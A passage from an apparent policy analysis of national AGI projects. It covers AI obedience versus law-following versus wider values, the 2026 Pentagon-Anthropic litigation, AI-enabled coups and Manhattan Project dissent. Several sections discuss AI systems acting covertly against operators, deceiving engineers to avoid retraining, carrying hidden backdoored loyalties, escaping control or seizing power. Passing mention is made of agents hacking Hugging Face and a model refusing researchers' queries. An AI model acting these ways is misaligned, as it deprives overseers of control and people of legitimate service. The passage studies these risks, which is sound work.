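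Bessent reported the most specific result, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). This goes beyond a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way to verify it, and a person could be "involved" just by approving whatever an AI recommended. He also said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement.

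Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimal safeguards for AI. When the interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, Realitatea reported in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

The two governments scheduled another round of talks for November 27. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what Chinese participants hoped to discuss. They wanted a common scale for grading AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen to a country that didn't. They also hoped to discuss how to bring more countries into the discussion.

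Agreeing on the first two would give the countries some of the definitions needed for a treaty, but it would not limit what either could train. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist who doubts that China is pursuing AGI, thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future," according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. For now, an American project that slowed down for safety would have no assurance that China would do the same.

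## Whom the system would obey: the chain of command or wider values

If a national project had enough time for safety work, its engineers would still have to decide whom the system should obey. People who write about such projects use "alignment" for three different goals:

- Command reliability means the system does what its authorized commanders order and nothing else.
- Obedience within the law means the system follows its commanders' orders but refuses illegal ones.
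- Wider values means the system also considers people outside the chain of command, and may refuse a legal order that would seriously harm them.

A system built with any of these goals would carry out most orders, such as repairing a radar or translating an intercepted message.

### One order, three systems

Suppose that after large protests against the government, the defense secretary orders a military AGI to buy phone-location records from data brokers, list everyone who attended, and break into the banks' computers to freeze those people's accounts. Suppose also that the law allows the purchase but not the hacking.

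A command-reliable system would check that the order came from the secretary and then carry it out in full. It would refuse the same order from an impostor, or from a colonel with no authority to give it.

A law-following system would compile the list but not freeze the bank accounts. If Congress later legalized the freezes, the system would carry those out too.

A system with wider values might refuse even to make the list, because people who knew about it would be afraid to protest again. Its designers would have to decide how far it could go beyond refusing. If it only refused and explained why, the secretary could assign the work to someone else. If it secretly corrupted the list or alerted a judge, it would be acting against its operators, which is much harder than a refusal to distinguish from loss of control.

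Now suppose a court orders the secretary to destroy the list and he tells the system to keep it. The law-following system would delete it, but the command-reliable one would keep it unless its designers had ranked the court above the secretary. So even command reliability requires some legal judgment about who is authorized to command, which the designers would have to make before a crisis.

### The case for command reliability

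Voters choose the president, the president appoints the defense secretary, and Congress controls the money. If a company or its model can refuse a lawful order, someone nobody elected is making military policy. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this argument about Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. As MeriTalk reported, he wrote that decisions about military operations "belong to the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company." (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

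Commanders also need to know what a system will do. A refusal is a nuisance during planning but could get people killed during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a May 2026 hearing on the Anthropic dispute, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

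This second argument supports careful testing more than it supports any particular goal. The government conceded in a parallel case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A model whose maker wanted only obedience could also behave unpredictably. Still, wider values add some uncertainty. Testers can check whether a system followed an order, but predicting how it would weigh strangers' interests in a situation nobody had imagined would be much harder.

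The Defense Department has chosen AI that reliably obeys the chain of command, although its documents mention the law. In July 2025, it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, whose usage policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, it told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." In a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 extended that demand to every AI contract.

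"Any lawful use" limits the department rather than the model. The department's commanders and lawyers decide whether a use is lawful, and the phrase does not require the system to check their work. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the dangers of relying on Claude, all of which involved the system no longer doing what its commanders wanted. He listed hidden biases, backdoors, a gradual "drift" in performance, and the possibility that Anthropic would disable or alter the model during a war.

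### What an obedient system makes possible

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought worry about a system that does exactly what its commanders want. In the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, they observe that even dictators need other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to keep power. Those people can refuse orders, as an elite KGB unit did in August 1991 when it declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler whose AI workforce reliably obeyed orders would not face such refusals. Aschenbrenner counted generals who refuse illegal orders among the traditional restraints on the government's use of force, but a project that replaced those generals' subordinates with obedient machines would weaken that restraint.

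Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe two further dangers. Officials or company leaders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and hack computers. Forethought's doubts about merging the laboratories rest largely on this concentration of power. Someone could also train a system to be secretly loyal to a particular person. It would behave normally in tests and follow ordinary orders, but would side with that person when it mattered. If it helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Early "sleeper agent" experiments, in which planted behavior survived safety training, make hidden loyalty more plausible, though a backdoor that triggers a single response is far simpler than a lasting loyalty to a person.

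The danger depends on how much work governments hand over to AI. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with systems that surpass top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and a president who still needed human soldiers could not rely on such systems alone. Soldiers' refusal to obey is an unreliable safeguard, since many have carried out criminal orders. But it has sometimes worked, and a military that removed it would need to replace it.

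Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and sharing the best systems all have problems. Rules work only if the people at the top can't quietly rewrite them, and those are the people most able to stage a coup. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would need to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, which a secret project would be reluctant to allow. Even then, the auditor might not know what to look for, because the person who planted the loyalty could choose an obscure trigger. Sharing the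 best systems makes them easier to steal.

Buying from several suppliers is a good defense against secret loyalties, since someone would have to corrupt several companies to control every system. It protects much less against open loyalties, because the suppliers could all agree to build systems that obey the president. A single national project would also leave the government with only one supplier.

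### Law-following AI

Requiring AI systems to obey only lawful orders might rule out the worst orders without letting engineers choose a moral code for everyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions. It defines an agent as an AI system that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defined a law-following AI as one that rigorously obeys a defined set of laws, interprets them as a lawyer would, and treats them as applying to it as they would to a person. It does this whether or not the person giving it orders wants it to.

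The proposal matters most in government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want officials to verify, before giving agents government power, that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. In the protest example, the secretary could still use the agent for almost everything he did, but he would need people to hack the banks, and some might refuse.

O'Keefe himself raises a legal objection. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so at present it has no legal duties to obey. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it. Designers could avoid the problem by having the system act as if it were a person. O'Keefe and his coauthors would go further and give agents actual legal duties without the rights of legal persons.

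Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds existing legal models for an entity that has duties without full personhood, but is less confident about the engineering. An agent might obey the law during tests and break it once people stopped watching. If so, a legal duty would not help much, because an AI might not care about the fines and prison terms that deter people.

It also matters who interprets the law. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that the CIA could legally waterboard prisoners, in opinions the department later withdrew. A system that accepted such opinions as binding would follow the law only as its commanders' lawyers described it, which is close to command reliability. A system that interpreted the law itself might refuse legal orders by mistake, and commanders would object that it was unpredictable, as they do with wider values. A reasonable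 compromise would have the system refuse only clearly illegal orders and pass doubtful ones to a court or an independent lawyer. This would stop the bank hacking, but probably not a practice that government lawyers had spent months building a legal case for.

Finally, laws can be out of date. Buying location records, for example, may be legal only because legislators never imagined a machine that could turn millions of records into a list of protesters in minutes.

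### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the disagreement over whom an AI should serve reached the courts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it agreed during negotiations to drop most of its remaining restrictions. It still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

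Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits partly by questioning whether Claude would reliably carry out commands, a worry that a general could share. He thought it could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Other arguments concerned people outside the chain of command. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company said that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values.

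The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say. On February 24 Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Michael later claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The policy was also only a contractual promise, since Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

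Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon never invoked the Defense Production Act.

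Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws. On March 4 Michael, who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued on March 9 in California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

In the California case, Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and ruled against it on most claims on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose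 another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Associated Press, 2026).

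The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In the California case, Lin examined a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit ruling because she thought the law in that case, too, required malicious intent.

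The Washington ruling could discourage some of the safeguards described above. Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, and O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that refuse illegal orders. A company would probably have to train these refusals into its models, and the Pentagon could call that manipulation. The Pentagon would have a weaker case against a refusal to break the law, since it could hardly claim to need illegal services. But Katsas wrote of functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary," which leaves much of the judgment to the Pentagon.

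Both rulings remained in effect in November 2026. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and Lin's order still blocked the broader measures. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The administration opposed the request on November 18, and the court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

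### Loss of control under each goal

Aschenbrenner recognized that choosing a goal does not give engineers a way to instill it. A system that only pretended to share its makers' goal could escape just as easily whether the project wanted obedience or wider values.

If engineers achieved command reliability, people would keep control in the most basic sense, because the system would stop when its commanders told it to. But command reliability would offer little protection against a careless order. A commander who told the system to disable an enemy's power grid might not understand its plan well enough to foresee the damage spreading to neighboring countries. The system would also obey a thief who could pass himself off as its commander.

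An AI that obeyed orders only within the law could avoid some harm that no commander had thought to forbid. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something that would be a crime if a person did it, so a law-following agent should have stopped before the attack. But an AI could gain a great deal of power legally, by renting computers, hiring people and persuading legislators to change the law. Current law also doesn't require an AI to let anyone switch it off, although Congress could pass a law that did.

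Giving the system wider values offers some protection even when the commander is malicious or the law is bad, but wider values are also the most dangerous to get slightly wrong. A system that believed its engineers were about to make it less humane would have a reason to deceive them. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the system decline orders but never resist correction or shutdown. But whoever controlled its training could remove its objections, so this approach would still depend on courts, legislators and staff who could restrain that person.

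Those human restraints also help people keep control of the AI. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and would have few people available to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

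## Dissent inside the Manhattan Project and what it implies for AI safety staff

The staff of a national AGI project would be among those best placed to restrain it, because they would see a dangerous result before any judge or legislator. The Manhattan Project shows how a secret government program can treat scientists who speak up. Its leaders quickly investigated a technical fear, that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They overruled or delayed political objections to the government's plans for using the bomb, and none of those objections changed a decision.

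### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that in 1942, when about eight physicists were working on the bomb in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. Philip Ball dates the trip to July 1943 in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, but Bethe's date of 1942 is more likely because the Berkeley discussions took place before Los Alamos opened.

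Bethe worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away and found such a fire extremely unlikely. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski to do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if fusing nuclei heat the air faster than electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided and that all the energy released stayed where it was produced.

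They reported the results in LA-602. Its summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that energy losses always exceed gains, so no self-sustaining reaction "is likely to be started." The margin was thinnest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a million kilograms of bomb material, all of it fissioning, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

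The three physicists ended LA-602 less confidently than their summary suggests, writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental evidence made further work highly desirable. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway nuclear reaction under any circumstances. LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so it cannot have persuaded anyone that the test was safe. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

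Oppenheimer took Teller's question about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere straight to his superior, and some of the best theorists in the country worked on it. But answering it took almost nothing away from the project, and the answer was reassuring, so the leaders never had to decide whether to stop.

They also shared the answer poorly. Bethe said Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when he saw the flash at Trinity. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst who wrote about nuclear planning, there is no evidence that the scientists asked civilian officials whether to accept the risk.

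### Compton's "three in a million"

Compton is often said to have set a limit on the risk he would accept. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's figure of three in a million for the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was not a matter of probabilities but "simply impossible." Ball points out that many of Compton's quotes in her article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared energy gains with losses, which does not produce a probability. The number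 has also changed in the retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

Bethe's certainty grew over time, too. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely." In an article first published in 1946, Bethe (2020) reassured the public by comparing the air around a bomb with the inside of stars, where similar reactions take millions of years. The evidence shows that Compton was worried, but not that he chose a number.

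### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave. By his later account, security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that the accusations were false, and his superiors let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland.

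Joseph Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, since his colleagues never heard his reason for leaving and so could not debate it. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes him as a notable exception at Los Alamos, where few people questioned whether to continue. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

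In March 1945 an official asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumors, and that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead. This supports Forethought's concern that a project founded to beat a rival might be hard to stop.

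### The Franck Report

The Met Lab had finished most of its main work by then, so its scientists had time to think about what would happen after the war. The Army ordered them to discuss this only in twos and threes, but the scientists held seminars anyway.

Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wrote a memorandum to President Roosevelt in March 1945 about the long-term dangers of atomic bombs. Albert Einstein wrote a letter asking the president to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

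Secretary of War Henry Stimson had meanwhile set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy, with a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence. The committee concluded on June 1 that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Some historians believe that President Truman made his decision later that day, after meeting Byrnes.

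Seven Met Lab scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished their report ten days later. They argued that by launching a surprise attack, the United States would lose support around the world, set off an arms race and make it harder to reach an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area. They also warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

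Compton sent the report to Stimson on June 12 with a covering memo, which Byers thinks he meant to blunt the report's effect. He assured Stimson that the scientific panel would soon give its own view, and he wrongly claimed that Franck's group had overlooked some of the arguments for using the bomb, such as the danger of prolonging the war. Four days later the panel, which included Compton, rejected the report, saying that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

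The panel may have been right that a demonstration would fail, but Franck's group had no chance to answer its objections. Even a seat on the Interim Committee might not have given the group enough influence. Ralph Bard, a committee member and the under secretary of the Navy, wrote on June 27 that the United States should warn Japan before using the bomb, but the plan did not change.

The Franck Report influenced the debate only after the government had used the bombs. The public could not read it until the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed it on May 1, 1946. The report then became the founding document of nuclear arms control, according to the Bulletin's *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016).

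### The Szilard petition and the Chicago poll

In July 1945, Szilard tried to reach Truman with a petition. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he wrote that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the project's scientists would have less excuse for staying silent. He softened the petition over several drafts to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17, the day after the Trinity test, and has 70 signatures. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They argued that the American lead in atomic power carried an "obligation of restraint."

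The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until military officials stopped it, arguing that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. Gest, who signed it there, recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that scientists at Oak Ridge and Chicago had been meeting to discuss these questions well before Trinity. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate the petition, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

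Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes how Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August 1, after the Army had issued the order to bomb Japan on July 25. Stimson's assistant filed the petition as "Secret," and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

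Compton had also asked Farrington Daniels, then director of the Met Lab, to poll its scientists. Daniels (1945) reported to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that section chiefs showed the questions to people one at a time, collected their answers in envelopes, and returned the questions to him, and he destroyed them. His memo dates the poll to Thursday, July 18, but July 18 was a Wednesday, so the poll probably took place on Thursday, July 12. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), 150 of the about 250 scientists who worked under Daniels answered.

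| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
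| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* says someone manipulated these figures to suggest that 87% of the scientists favored some kind of military use. The first three rows add up to 87%, but they include everyone who wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender before the full use of the bomb. An official could just as accurately have reported that 85% opposed going straight to full military use. The most popular option was also ambiguous, since some voters may have taken "military demonstration" to mean bombing a military base and others something less destructive. Groves held back the poll along with the petition, and Truman never saw it.

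### What happened to the dissenters

After the war, Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard. He wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had disclosed secrets to the British, but found nothing he could use. The less famous signers of Szilard's petition had less protection. Someone in the government drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when the person had left the project. The researcher Gene Dannen infers in notes to the petition that officials used these lists to retaliate. Few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war. Retaliation explains only part of this, because although many could not get security clearances, others no longer wanted to do the work.

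Oppenheimer, who had helped stop the petition, later became the best-known victim. In 1949 he chaired a committee of government advisers that opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the program anyway. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty and revoked his clearance, citing his past Communist associations. The charges against him had also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

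The hearing was badly unfair. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, arranged for the FBI to tap the phone of Oppenheimer's lawyer, and the commission's own lawyer received accounts of confidential conversations between Oppenheimer and his lawyer (McMillan, 2018, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had violated its own rules.

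Some scientists opposed the hydrogen bomb without losing their careers. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, who served on the same committee, condemned it in stronger language than Oppenheimer did, and neither faced a hearing. Besides opposing the bomb, Oppenheimer had left-wing associations and a powerful enemy in Strauss. Other scientists could not be sure which of these had mattered most, so the case gave all of them a reason to keep quiet.

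### What AI safety staff can do now

An employee of a private AI laboratory can resign and explain why. Jan Leike did this in May 2024, when he left OpenAI's Superalignment team and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, where he could continue the same research. Staff can also publish evidence that a method fails, although their employers may have to approve the paper.

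AI safety staff can also sign open letters. In a June 2024 letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. "Pacing the Frontier," from July 2026, is a more recent example. Companies and governments don't have to act on such letters, but legislators and journalists can read them without waiting for a manager to pass them on.

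California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers only staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate, but the act does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but Congress had not passed it when California's act took effect.

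A 2013 defense law separately protects employees of federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. AI researchers could find this standard hard to meet. A researcher who catches a model deceiving its testers has good reason to worry but may not be able to say what disaster will follow. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

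A classified project would take away most of these options. Staff could still resign, but they could not explain why if their reasons were secret. If the project had absorbed every leading laboratory, they would also have no competitor to join. They would need permission to publish anything about their work, and publishing an open letter describing a dangerous test result could be a crime.

Whistleblowers could still go to an inspector general or, through approved procedures, to Congress. But California's act would not protect federal employees, and the 2013 law does not cover contractors' work for intelligence agencies. A separate federal law prohibits officials from revoking someone's clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, but since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, courts have had little power to review the reasons for a clearance decision. An official who wanted to silence a safety researcher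 could therefore still try to end their work on the project by revoking their clearance, as was done to Oppenheimer.

### How far the comparison holds

Most Manhattan Project scientists did not dissent. The 70 people who signed the final petition were a tiny fraction of the project's workforce, though this exaggerates their isolation because most workers did not know they were building a bomb. Most scientists who answered the Chicago poll wanted some kind of demonstration first, but only three wanted to keep the bomb secret and unused. Chicago was also not typical, because its scientists were under less pressure than those at Los Alamos. Pressure might likewise make AI safety staff least likely to speak up in the final months of a race, when their warnings would matter most.

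The Chicago dissenters expected the bomb to work and objected to what the government would do with it. An AI researcher might object in a similar way to an order to spy on protesters. But a researcher who thinks the system will escape its operators' control is closer to Teller in 1942, because losing control would endanger the project's leaders too, which gives them a strong reason to listen.

However, Bethe could largely answer Teller's question with physics that his colleagues already accepted. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control, and their estimates of the risk differ widely, so a director who did not want to believe a warning could easily find an expert who disagreed with it. Even a 10% risk, the low end of what laboratory researchers typically told Harris and Harris, is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

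Acting on an AI warning would also be far more disruptive. If a test suggested that a model was deceiving its operators, the project might have to stop for months while a rival caught up. The director would then have to weigh the technical evidence against the risk of losing the race, as Stimson's advisers weighed the Franck Report against the war. Compton and Oppenheimer handled both kinds of concern in the Manhattan Project and were much more receptive to the kind that did not require a change of plan.

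## Civilian or military control, and the Atomic Energy Act

The Manhattan Project's scientists did not change how the government used the bomb, but within about a year they had helped decide who would run the nuclear program in peacetime. Congress gave it to a civilian commission in 1946. But by 1961 the military held about 90% of the weapons, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission. A national AGI project would also raise the question of who should run it, and the commission's history shows that civilian control can weaken over time even when it is established by law.

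### The fight over the 1946 law

At the end of the war, American officials expected a largely civilian commission to take over the Manhattan Project, according to the Department of Energy. They disagreed about how civilian it should be. War Department lawyers drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. Their early plan, as the Arms Control Association describes it, had nine part-time commissioners, five of them civilians and four of them Army and Navy officers. A powerful administrator, who could be a serving officer, would run daily operations, and critics expected him to dominate the commissioners.

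The May-Johnson bill also threatened people who broke its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists at Oak Ridge and the Met Lab objected, because they had tolerated military control during the war but wanted to exchange research freely again. They lobbied Congress and ran what the American Physical Society calls an unprecedented publicity campaign. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill, and President Truman withdrew his support.

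On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill that called for five full-time civilian commissioners. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman (1946) asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians." He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, such as plutonium. He thought the disadvantages of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own the material. Atomic Archive reports that Groves objected to the bill's weak security provisions and small military role. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the job were part-time.

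In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves told McMahon's committee that a British physicist had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents, and Congress toughened the bill. It changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information." Groves also persuaded Vandenberg to propose an amendment giving the military a formal voice, according to the Nuclear Museum. Truman signed the bill on August 1.

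The scientists got the civilian commissioners they wanted but lost badly on secrecy. They had protested against ten-year sentences, but the Atomic Energy Act allowed the death penalty for people who disclosed secrets with intent to injure the United States.

### What the Act created

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* established the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After an initial two years, members served staggered five-year terms. The General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired when it opposed the hydrogen bomb, had nine civilian members. A joint committee of the House and Senate oversaw the commission.

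Vandenberg's amendment created a Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy departments. The commission had to consult it on military matters and keep it fully informed. If the committee thought the commission was harming the armed services' work, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the Navy, and either secretary could take the dispute to the president for a final decision. The president also had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year.

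The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants able to make it. It had to pay just compensation to the material's previous owners. Private researchers could keep production facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still run the government's plants under contract, but had to accept frequent inspections and obey the commission's safety and security rules.

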